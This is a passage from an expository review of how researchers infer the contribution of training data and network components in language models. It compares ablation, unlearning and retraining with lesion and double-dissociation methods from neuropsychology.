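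In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these backup heads work. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. In the intact model, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Disabling the three main name movers changed this lead by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

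A researcher who tested only the name movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Testing the backups alone would not have revealed their role either. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component to anyone who examines the intact model's components only one at a time. They found the backups by looking for heads whose removal did more damage once the name movers had been removed. When they first removed three other heads instead, whose removal did about as much damage, the search worked no better than chance. The backups therefore seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

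Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with 7 billion weights recalls facts. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

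In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found partial, erratic self-repair after disabling single attention heads in several families of models. On some tokens it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. They attributed perhaps 30 percent of the effect to normalisation, a step that rescales the combined output of all components. Disabling one component tends to make the total smaller, and rescaling then amplifies the rest. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

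Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their view, the components that appear to compensate were already active in the intact model, pushing against the signal that the researchers later removed. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting their signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution $E$ of most later components roughly followed a straight line:

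$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal less as the signal gets weaker. An emergency backup would stay at its usual level until the signal failed, then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had chosen components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. If they are right, self-repair comes more from reduced opposition than from backups becoming active. In either case, disabling the main component understates what it contributes in the intact model.

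Self-repair may matter less in large models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) repeated the name task with six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, was still missing 0.38 logits. The smallest model had counterweights worth 1.1 logits to release, compared with 0.2 in the largest. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that large models repair themselves as well as small ones.

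Self-repair can occur when weights are changed, as in unlearning, as well as when components are switched off. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model less precisely, the heads' direct support for the right name fell by 1.70 logits, but the name's lead fell by only 0.54. Gradient ascent continues until the model does badly on the forget set, so it presumably also disables any backups that help with those texts. Self-repair seems more likely to hide the effect of unlearning on a behaviour that the forget loss does not measure, such as answering fractions questions when the forget set consists of recipes. Researchers can check for self-repair by holding other components at the outputs they had before the intervention. When Gong and colleagues did this with the backup heads, the right name's lead fell sharply.

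### Rebuilding during unlearning

Unlike self-repair, training on the retain set involves learning. If that set contains arithmetic, the model may regain any lost ability with fractions before anyone tests for it. A simple check is to repeat the unlearning with a retain set that contains no arithmetic. If the ability then disappears, training on the first retain set probably maintained it.

Training on retained data during unlearning may not bring the unlearned model closer to the retraining reference, even though the reference also learns from that data. The reference trains from scratch on all of it, while the unlearned model trains briefly on a small sample after it has already learned from the forget set.

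Training on the retained data can restore too little. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) mathematically analyses a method that trains a model first on random labels for the forget set and then on the retained data. The second stage can make the model match the retraining reference on the retained data, but not in general on other questions that resemble the forget set. Researchers often care most about those questions.

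It can also bring back what the model learned from the forget set, as further training did in the TOFU experiment by Yoon and colleagues.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) shows that later training can enable a language model to reproduce an email address it saw earlier. The researchers trained models on text that contained each address only once. A model could not reproduce some addresses soon after seeing them, but could later, as it trained on text with similar names. The researchers identified 177 such cases, then repeated the relevant stretch of training without the text that overlapped with the names. The model no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses. More training was not enough in itself. When the researchers repeated the training for four addresses with fresh data, the model came to reproduce them only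 about 36 percent of the time.

The addresses came from the earlier text, but the model could produce them only because of the later text. A retain set can have the same effect as the later text. The behaviour would then return with content that still came from the forgotten data, although its return might look like evidence that those data were unnecessary.

How well a fact survives also depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how closely facts are connected by recording which people and things appear together in the source text. Well-connected facts were harder to remove with one method, but the model forgot them most under gradient ascent with a term that keeps other predictions stable. So a fact that survives unlearning does not necessarily have more sources than one that disappears.

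### Recovery and degeneracy in the brain

Brains also compensate for damage, and people often regain abilities after a stroke as surviving tissue adapts. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) notes that this can continue for years. Different structures can also do the same job, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Two people may rely on different sets of regions for the same task, so damage to the same region may cause a deficit in only one of them. A researcher who averages over many patients can then miss the region's contribution.

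Seghier and Price discuss the neurobiologist Paul Grobstein's argument that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but cannot prove it necessary. If an animal still performs a task after losing part of its brain, the remaining circuits must be adequate. If it fails, they may still be adequate, because the damage may be disturbing them from a distance. Karl Lashley had observed that deficits in animals often disappear when researchers change the input or the context, or even make a second lesion. The rats that could not press a lever properly under muscimol, but could after permanent lesions, fit Grobstein's argument well.

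Seghier and Price accept the argument where the effect of a lesion changes over time or differs between people or situations. Where it does neither, they think researchers can sometimes infer necessity. They also ask whether a damaged region was necessary if the deficit lasts only until other circuits adapt. They prefer to call such regions "critical" to avoid this difficulty.

Only half of Grobstein's argument applies to unlearning. If a model fails on fractions after unlearning the recipes, the remaining data may still be adequate to teach fractions, since unlearning may have damaged an ability that those data support. But if the model succeeds, that does not prove the remaining data are adequate, because what it learned from the recipes may still be in its weights. Destroyed tissue, by contrast, cannot help an animal perform a task. To prove that the remaining data are adequate, researchers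 have to train a model on them alone.

### When survival is the right answer

Whether compensation is a problem depends on whether researchers are asking about the network or its training data. If they want to know which heads GPT-2 normally uses to choose "Anna", backup heads are a problem because they hide the contribution of the name movers.

In an experiment on the effect of training data, a behaviour's survival without that data can be the correct result. If a model trained without the recipes learns fractions equally well from textbooks, the recipes were not necessary and their origin effect is zero. This estimate needs no correction for the textbooks, because they would still have been in the training data if the recipes had been left out. Unlearning the recipes may lead to an overestimate of their role, because the unlearned model has had no chance to learn from the textbooks what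 it originally learned from the recipes.

Results in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) show how large the difference can be. The researchers chose training examples that a classifier had memorised only weakly, then compared its accuracy on them with that of retrained and unlearned versions:

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten examples (%) | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
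| Original | 100.0 | – |
| Retrained without the examples | 73.6 | −26.4 |
| Trained further on retained data only | 82.9 | −17.1 |
| Trained on random labels | 36.2 | −63.8 |

The retrained model had never seen these examples but still classified nearly three quarters of them correctly, because it had learned enough from the other data. Training on random labels made the examples look more than twice as important as they were, while further training on the retained data made them look less important.

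Other data can replace the forgotten data even if the original model learned little from the replacements. Suppose the model was trained on the recipes first. By the time it reached the textbooks, it could already predict the exercises well, so they changed its weights very little. Without the recipes, it would have learned much more from the same textbooks. Borkar and colleagues observed something similar when they removed certain personal data and retrained their models, which could then memorise other people's data instead.

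Removing the influence of some data from a finished model cannot reproduce what the model would have learned from the other data in its absence. An unlearning method also has to teach the model this, as GUDA tries to do by training an image generator on pictures from the remaining classes.

### Two corpora that teach the same thing

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test if its training data include corpus A, corpus B or both, and 10 percent if they include neither. Neither corpus is necessary for the higher score, because removing either one alone leaves the score at 80 percent, but removing both lowers it by 70 points.

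The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the 70 points between them. Imagine adding the corpora to the training data one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises each time. The Shapley value of a corpus is the average rise when that corpus arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R)) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of corpora, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of corpora that come before corpus $i$, and $v$ is the score of a model trained with a given set. If A comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 80. If it comes second, it adds nothing:

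$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(80 - 10) + (80 - 80)\right] = 35$$

B also gets 35, so the two values add up to 70. This is a reasonable way to share credit, for instance if a developer wants to pay the owners of both corpora. It does not predict the result of any removal, since no removal lowers the score by 35 points.

Unlearning could give yet another result. If the model uses the same weights for what it learned from both corpora, unlearning either A or B, each in a fresh copy, might lower its score from 80 to 10. The two drops would then add up to 140 points, although the corpora together account for only 70.

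The main drawback of the Shapley value is the number of scores it requires. An exact calculation for eight datasets needs a score for every combination, which means 256 models. For the 48 datasets that Zhao and colleagues unlearned, it would take about 281 trillion. Brain researchers have the same problem getting enough patients. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which also gives 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions. They had fewer than 80 patients for each half, so they trained a program to predict the missing scores.

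Analysing regions jointly seems to help. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) used the lesions of 581 stroke patients and invented rules for how damage to certain brain areas would impair an imaginary function. Under some of the rules, two areas were redundant. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check four inference methods against them. The two methods that analysed all areas together were considerably more accurate. The two that analysed one area at a time wrongly implicated several uninvolved areas, even when the function depended on only one area.

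### Lesioning every part of a small network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) show what researchers can miss by removing one part at a time. They used a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a human player. They disabled each neuron and connection in turn, then many combinations.

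Removing only neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm, which suggested that the neuron was unimportant. Yet the most harmful single cut was to one of those 11 connections, the one from neuron 0 to itself.

Neuron 0 stands for taking no action. Neuron −4 excites it, while its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player does nothing too often. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores normal play, although cutting that input alone has no effect. Similarly, in the Sprague effect in animals, a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses a deficit caused by the first.

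Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, while neuron −4 had a negative value, so on average the network played better without it. They conclude that single lesions give biased results. But a Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over many networks, most of which have lost other parts as well. On the narrower question of whether the otherwise intact network needs neuron 0, the single lesion correctly showed that it does not.

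Training data could interact in a similar way. Suppose one collection of text teaches a wrong rule for adding fractions and another corrects it. Removing only the corrections makes the model worse at adding fractions, removing both collections makes it better again, and removing only the wrong rule changes nothing. A researcher who removed one collection at a time might conclude that the model learned to add fractions from the corrections, when they had only kept it from using the wrong rule.

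### Facts that a model can infer

Other data can make a forgotten fact easier to predict without stating it. Yang and Yeung examined TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Its creators provide a model trained on only 90 percent of these authors. On questions about the other 10 percent, this model's loss on the correct answers was about 0.5 to 2 nats, which corresponds to probabilities of 61 to 14 percent. For comparable questions about facts that no model had learned, the loss was about 8 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

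The retrained model could therefore predict quite well the answers it had not been trained on. Yang and Yeung attribute this to style, which the model can learn from the answers about the other authors. Much of a TOFU answer is stock phrasing, so the low loss probably reflects familiar wording more than correct guesses of an author's name.

This makes unlearning hard to judge without a retrained model. Yang and Yeung's screen compares forgotten facts with never-learned ones, so a model could pass it on TOFU only by reaching a loss near 8. All 16 unlearned models failed in each of three runs, and the retrained reference model would presumably have failed too. A researcher who continued unlearning until the loss reached 8 would remove knowledge that the remaining data support and overstate what the forgotten data had contributed.

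Yang and Yeung prove that no selection rule of this kind can always work. Two cases can look identical to someone without a retrained model, even though the retained data imply the forgotten fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two, so a rule that gives the same answer for both must be wrong in at least one.

They also suggest a way to estimate how much difference the forgotten data made:

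$$G = L_{\text{retrained}}(F) - L_{\text{original}}(F)$$

The origin effect, measured as loss, is close to zero if the model can work out the facts from the retained data. To estimate it without retraining, Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence into the prompt of the base model, which had learned none of the facts, and used its loss in place of the retrained model's. They tested the estimate on invented facts that the retained text implied to five different degrees. It ranked the cases almost as the retrained models did, with a correlation of 0.97, and its average error was 1.7 nats. The method can therefore give a good idea of whether overlap matters if the researcher knows which retained texts are relevant to the fact. Yang and Yeung knew this because they had constructed the overlap themselves.

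### Where the forget set ends

How much the sources overlap depends on what the researcher includes in the forget set. The Harry Potter novels have a smaller origin effect than all text about Harry Potter, and both results are correct, because a model trained without the novels can still learn the story from reviews, summaries and fan fiction.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* shows how much the result can depend on which overlapping text is deleted. When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the recited passages, retrained models could still complete about 40 percent of them. When they also deleted text that overlapped more loosely, the figure was about 1 percent. The deleted text was therefore necessary for about 60 percent of the recitations in the first case and about 99 percent in the second. Near-copies and shorter matching phrases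 explain many of the surviving recitations, but some passages followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

Finding all of the relevant text can be hard. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched training corpora for traces of songs and books. In one corpus, at least 147 documents contained matching words from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up". They found lines from it in lyrics pages, computer code, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Matching text can also predate the work itself. "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, shares about 20 percent of its text with a corpus older than the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

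Jha and colleagues also used search programs to collect forget sets for 50 works at a time, then tried to make models unlearn the exact wording of those works. With one search method, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by an average of 21 percent for the requested works and 23 percent for works outside the request. The drops were about 2 percent each for Qwen3-8B, and 43 and 31 percent for the larger OLMo-3-32B. When the forget set was the test passages themselves, the models could reproduce almost none of the requested passages, but they also lost many others. Some of this collateral loss may be general damage from the unlearning method rather than a result of the choice of text.

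Widening the forget set $F$ does not always make an experiment more informative. If $F$ includes enough text, every behaviour disappears, since a model that has never seen English can't answer any question in English. If $F$ contains the textbooks as well as the recipes, we can learn little from a large effect about what the recipes contributed.

Even the Shapley value depends on how the researcher divides the data. Suppose that corpus A consists of two halves, either of which alone would bring the score to 80 percent. If the researcher counts the halves as separate corpora, each of the three equal contributors gets 23.3 points. The text of corpus A now receives 46.7 points instead of 35, and corpus B receives 23.3, although the data and the model are the same.

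## What single and double dissociations show

A drop in one behaviour is more informative if researchers also measure another. If an intervention impairs both behaviours, the result is an association. If it impairs one and spares the other, the result is a single dissociation. A double dissociation requires two interventions, with behaviour A worse after the first than after the second, and behaviour B worse after the second than after the first.

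H.M. provides half of a famous double dissociation. He could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could repeat six digits in order and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. This fits easily with theories of the 1960s, in which information passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. H.M.'s operation might have damaged only the later stage.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes K.F., the patient who provided the other half of the double dissociation. After a severe head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits, but he could still commit new material to long-term memory normally. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Tim Shallice about K.F., he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible. The case helped persuade researchers that information can enter long-term memory without passing through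 the short-term store for spoken words.

### Why a single dissociation proves little

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955, was concerned that researchers were reading too much into single dissociations. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If a patient can still tell them apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specialised for vision, or they might serve both senses, with vision more vulnerable to the damage.

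A single dissociation can arise because one task is easier than the other. In Karl Lashley's experiments, destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, in any location, impaired its ability to run a complex maze, but destroying up to 50 percent had no effect in a simpler maze. A researcher who tested only rats with 30 percent lesions would have found a single dissociation between the mazes, only because the second was easier. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which is not enough to conclude that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

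Test scores can also make equal damage look unequal. Suppose a model takes two tests, each measuring a different ability, by choosing between two answers to each question. Unlearning reduces the right answer's lead by 2 logits on every question. On the first test, where the lead was 6 logits, the probability of the right answer falls from 99.8 to 98.2 percent. On the second, where the lead was 1 logit, it falls from 73 to 27 percent. The first ability seems almost unaffected only because its score started near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect.

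A researcher who claims that a behaviour was spared therefore needs a test that would have registered any loss. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) compares most measures to an old barometer whose needle sometimes sticks until someone taps the case, so the pressure may have changed even if the needle hasn't moved.

Associations are no easier to interpret, because one injury may damage two separate functions that occupy neighbouring parts of the brain. Similarly, unlearning may impair two behaviours because both came from the forgotten data, or because the procedure damaged the model generally.

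### Two forget sets and two behaviours

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on fractions and 80 percent on questions about maps. Researchers make one copy of it unlearn a set of cookery books and another copy unlearn a set of travel guides:

| Model | Fractions (%) | Maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 |
| Cookery books unlearned | 40 | 75 |
| Travel guides unlearned | 74 | 42 |

If more damage never raises either score, the table cannot be explained by saying that both procedures did the same kind of damage and one did more of it. The copy that unlearned the cookery books scored lower than the other copy on fractions (40 percent against 74), which would mean it had more damage, but higher on maps (75 percent against 42), which would mean it had less.

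In symbols, let the fractions score be $f(d)$ and the maps score $g(d)$, where neither function ever rises. With $d_1$ for the cookery books and $d_2$ for the travel guides,

$$f(d_1) < f(d_2) \Rightarrow d_1 > d_2, \qquad g(d_1) > g(d_2) \Rightarrow d_1 < d_2$$

which is a contradiction. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the general result for measures of visual awareness. If two measures both depend on one underlying quantity, and neither ever falls as that quantity rises, they cannot form a double dissociation. The same proof works for measures that never rise.

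The result depends on only weak assumptions about the tests. It allows for one score collapsing suddenly while the other declines slowly, so a difference in fragility can't explain the pattern. The tests can miss small losses as long as the large differences are real. The units don't matter either, because the contradiction remains under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

To establish a double dissociation, researchers have to compare the two interventions on the same test. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on fractions and 75 percent on maps after mild damage, and 50 percent on fractions and 20 percent on maps after severe damage. Fractions are the weaker subject after mild damage and maps are the weaker subject after severe damage. Both scores are lower after severe damage, however, so a single scale of severity can explain the apparent double dissociation. Shallice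 called such patterns resource artefacts.

#### When damage can raise a score

The proof also fails if damage sometimes improves performance. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) give an example in which one process contributes $p$ to a score and another, which depends entirely on the first, contributes $-p^2$. The total, $p - p^2$, rises until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then falls, so changing a single quantity in one direction can first raise a score and then lower it.

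This could happen in unlearning. A longer run does more damage through the forget loss but also allows more repair through training on the retain set. If repair sometimes outpaces damage, two runs that differ only in length could produce a crossed table.

In the table, both scores are lower for each copy than for the original model, but one score is higher in the first copy and the other is higher in the second. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner call this combination a reversed association. It rules out a single process as long as more of that process always moves a given score in the same direction, even if we don't know beforehand which direction that is.

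### Two kinds of damage

Two different kinds of nonspecific damage could still explain the table. Recipes are full of numerals, so gradient ascent on cookery books might make the model worse at handling numbers, which it needs throughout the fractions test but only for the occasional distance in the maps test. Travel guides are full of place names, and making the model worse at handling those would harm its performance on the maps test far more than on the fractions test.

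In this case, the model may have learned fractions from school textbooks and maps from atlases. A model retrained without the cookery books would still score 80 percent on both tests, and so would one retrained without the travel guides. All four origin effects would be zero, and the whole crossed pattern would be method error.

Davies discusses the equivalent explanation for patients. Two tasks may use the same two components of the mind, with one task demanding more of the first and the other more of the second. Partial damage to the first component in one patient and to the second in another then produces a double dissociation, even though the tasks share all their components.

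### The dispute over separate modules

Neuropsychologists usually cite double dissociations to argue that two tasks depend on separate components, or modules. The argument assumes that the pattern is not a fluke, that no single shared resource explains it, that damage leaves the rest of the mind organised as before, and that separate modules are the best explanation. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions.

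#### Is the pattern a fluke?

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a network with only one mechanism that still seemed to show double dissociations. They argue that these were the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times and report the two most opposite results, chance alone will produce a double dissociation.

Researchers can respond by looking for the same pattern again. For decades after a brain operation, another patient, J.B., could hold only two or three spoken items in mind, although her long-term verbal memory was normal, like K.F.'s. Statistics also help. If each test in the table contained 100 questions, the gaps of 34 and 33 points between the copies would be about five times their standard errors. The drop from 80 to 75 percent on maps could easily be chance, but the argument doesn't depend on that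 drop.

A double dissociation between individuals can also coexist with a strong association across a group. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to a bundle of nerve fibres involved in language. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73. Yet one patient named 95 percent of pictures and repeated 60 percent of words, while another named 28 percent and repeated 100 percent. A good theory has to explain both the correlation and these exceptions. In an unlearning study with many forget sets, differences in how much general damage each set causes could likewise make two behaviours rise and fall together, even if a few sets mainly affect one or the other.

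#### Could one shared resource explain it?

The monotonicity result answers this objection for any double dissociation that crosses in the right way. Experiments on artificial neural networks are mostly consistent with that result. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reviews simulations in which networks learned regular and irregular patterns and were then damaged in various ways. When knowledge was spread over many units, properly controlled experiments produced only single dissociations, in which the regular patterns were more robust. Some early, very small networks had shown double dissociations, but mainly because individual neurons were acting as modules.

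#### Does damage leave the rest unchanged?

Under this assumption, which Davies calls subtractivity, brain damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones. Patients may still use their remaining components in new ways. Researchers also assume universality, meaning that all healthy people have the same basic mental architecture. Without it, two patients might differ because their minds were organised differently before their injuries.

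In *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017) checked for reorganisation in J.B. by scanning her brain while she judged which letters rhymed with B, a task she could still do. The damaged region on the left, which normally helps to store speech sounds briefly, showed no activity. Broca's area, which healthy people use to rehearse sounds silently, was active. Her remaining ability therefore seemed to rely on a surviving part of the normal system, which supports the neuropsychologists' assumption in this case.

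#### Are separate modules the best explanation?

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) provides the best-known counterexample. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, Plaut trained a network to work out the meanings of written words. Some connections carried information forward from spelling to meaning, and others formed loops that refined the result. Concrete words such as "tree" had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the loops and relied less on the forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the loops mainly impaired concrete words, even though neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

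Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. The two sets of connections have different functions, so the double dissociation does reveal a division in the network, though not the division between abstract and concrete words that a researcher might have inferred from the deficits.

Shallice himself pointed out another counterexample. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation if one can see at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other can see at 15 but not at 9. The visual field is continuous, so nobody would call these two places separate modules. Even when a system has modules, double dissociations may not reveal them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports this result from damaging the parts of a simple electrical system. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that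 double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence.

Dunn and Kirsner argued in 1988 that inferring separate modules from a double dissociation is not generally valid, and returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Even their reversed association shows only that more than one process is involved. Kadlec and van Rooij's example shows that one of these processes may depend entirely on the other.

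Davies accepts that the inference is not logically valid but doesn't think neuropsychology needs it to be. Scientists routinely choose the best available explanation without being able to rule out all the others. The case of K.F. made one theory of memory much less plausible and another more so, and evidence normally does no more than that. The conclusion can also be more modest than critics assume. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), Shallice considered the strictest definition of a module too rigid and preferred to speak of functionally different subsystems, which work on partly different principles and can operate without each other, though perhaps less efficiently.

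Davies is more convincing than his critics about method, since they mostly refute a rule that few researchers would defend. But their counterexamples still matter, because the case for a best explanation depends on which alternatives it has been compared with, and Plaut added a serious one.

### From modules to training data

A claim about which training data taught a model a skill can be true even if the model has no separate module for that skill. A model may have learned fractions from cookery books even if that knowledge is spread over all its layers. Plaut's network and the blind spots therefore do not refute the claim that the cookery books contributed more to the model's knowledge of fractions and the travel guides more to its knowledge of maps.

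Some of the other objections are also weaker for models. Researchers can begin with two copies of the same model, so they do not have to assume that the two started out alike, as they would with two patients. They can choose the forget sets before seeing any results and repeat the experiment with different random seeds, which makes them less likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect. Subtractivity remains doubtful, since training on a retain set can add knowledge as well as preserve it.

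The way Plaut's network produced its double dissociation is a greater problem. His two lesions damaged different connections, and the two kinds of words depended on those connections to different degrees. Gradient ascent on recipes and on travel guides also changes different weights, and performance on tests of fractions and maps may depend on those weights to different degrees. If so, the double dissociation reveals something about how the finished model is organised. Showing where the model's abilities came from requires a further inference, which neuropsychologists never have to make.

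Models in Zhu and colleagues' study forgot subjects after unlearning generated textbooks that they had never trained on. Unlearning newly written cookery books and travel guides might therefore produce much the same table, even though the model had learned nothing from them.

A double dissociation still rules out one general kind of damage as the cause of both drops, which supports the claim that the two behaviours depend on different content. To connect that content to particular training data, researchers need a comparison with retrained models.

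### UnTrac's test of task and format

Isonuma and Titov made such a comparison in an experiment on UnTrac, their unlearning method. They worried that unlearning one task might impair another merely because both require answers in the same format. A model that unlearns a task with numerical answers, for instance, might stop giving numbers altogether.

The experiments crossed task with format to separate their effects. In the first, the test questions asked which number comes after another, and the model had to answer in digits. The four training datasets covered every combination of two tasks (finding the next number or counting the letters in a word) and two formats (digits or words). In the second, the tasks were finding the character left over after removing others from a string and identifying a word's part of speech, and the answers were letters or digits.

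Each dataset contained 256 examples. Isonuma and Titov trained T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion weights, on all four datasets of an experiment together, then unlearned each one separately. They also retrained the model without each dataset to measure its true influence. The table gives the average influence over four runs, rescaled so that the four scores in each column have the same average and spread:

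| Training dataset | UnTrac, first experiment | Retraining, first experiment | UnTrac, second experiment | Retraining, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Same task, different format | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Different task, same format | −0.57 | −1.06 | −0.41 | −1.03 |
| Different task, different format | −1.21 | −0.89 | −1.25 | −0.96 |

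UnTrac correctly gave both datasets that shared the test's task more influence than either dataset with a different task. Isonuma and Titov conclude that format did not affect UnTrac too much. But format affected UnTrac's scores much more than it affected the datasets' true influence, as measured by retraining. Averaged over the two tasks, sharing the test's format raised a dataset's UnTrac score by 0.87 in the first experiment and 1.08 in the second. With retraining, the differences were only 0.20 and 0.13.

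For datasets with a different task, sharing the format raised their influence according to UnTrac but slightly lowered it according to retraining. The extra influence UnTrac measured was therefore an error in the method, of the kind Isonuma and Titov had worried about. The error was too small to reverse the order of the tasks here, but an error of this size could reverse it where the true differences between tasks are smaller.

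UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test questions instead, came closer to retraining, with format effects of −0.12 and 0.34. No one could have known from the original UnTrac scores alone that so much of the format effect was spurious.

The experiment crosses two properties of the training data but measures only one behaviour at a time, so it cannot show a double dissociation. To show one, Isonuma and Titov would also have had to test the model on the other task and see whether the pattern reversed.

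### Language models with artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Researchers have recently begun to damage language models deliberately and assess the effects with tests based on those for aphasia patients.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this with five models of about 1 billion weights each. They set to zero between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer. The component was part of either the attention mechanism or the feed-forward network, which processes each position in a text separately. The damaged models then wrote passages, answered comprehension questions and repeated phrases. Another language model checked 112,426 of their responses for symptoms such as unclear meaning, repetition and broken sentences.

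Feed-forward damage was slightly more harmful overall, causing at least one symptom in 59.4 percent of responses, compared with 56.8 percent for attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often made the text vague, formulaic or irrelevant, while attention damage caused disproportionately more problems with fluency and the forms of words. If the two differed only in severity, attention damage should not have caused more of any symptom. The differences were small, but they remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms.

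Lesions in early layers mainly disturbed grammar and meaning, while lesions somewhat past the middle more often disturbed fluency and word forms. The overall patterns of symptoms differed from those in people with aphasia. Roll and colleagues also caution that a lesion is a stress test that can put a model into states it never encountered in training, so the symptoms do not directly reveal what the damaged component normally does.

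*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted approach. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then searched for attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The targets included Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and fragmented, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. In the main comparison of methods, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, story and target. The heads found for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably.

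This success is weaker evidence for separate systems than it may seem. The search tested many lesions and kept those that produced the desired symptoms, so it favoured the tails of the distribution that Juola and Plunkett warned about. The same classifier guided the search and judged the result, although human experts agreed with 90 percent of its labels. The experiment shows that lesions with the desired effects exist, but the overlap suggests that they don't correspond to cleanly separate modules.

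Neither study can show from which texts a model learned its grammar or vocabulary. Every batch of training text can adjust both the attention and the feed-forward weights, so setting a component to zero removes what it learned from every batch. If attention damage impairs fluency more and feed-forward damage impairs meaning more, that difference is about what the components do. Two models trained on different texts might show the same pattern, and Roll and colleagues did find similar symptom profiles in three families of models.

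### Difficulty, frequency and ease of forgetting

Differences in test difficulty cannot produce a properly crossed double dissociation, but they can distort its size. In the table of cookery books and travel guides, the largest drops were 40 points on fractions and 38 on maps. These similar drops do not show that the books contributed equally to the two abilities, because a point may be easier to lose on one test than on the other.

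Starting both tests at 80 percent avoids the worst ceiling effects but doesn't solve this problem. It is better to match the tests by choosing questions on which unlearning irrelevant text lowers both scores by about the same amount. Researchers should also report log probabilities, which can reveal losses before the model changes its answer and accuracy falls.

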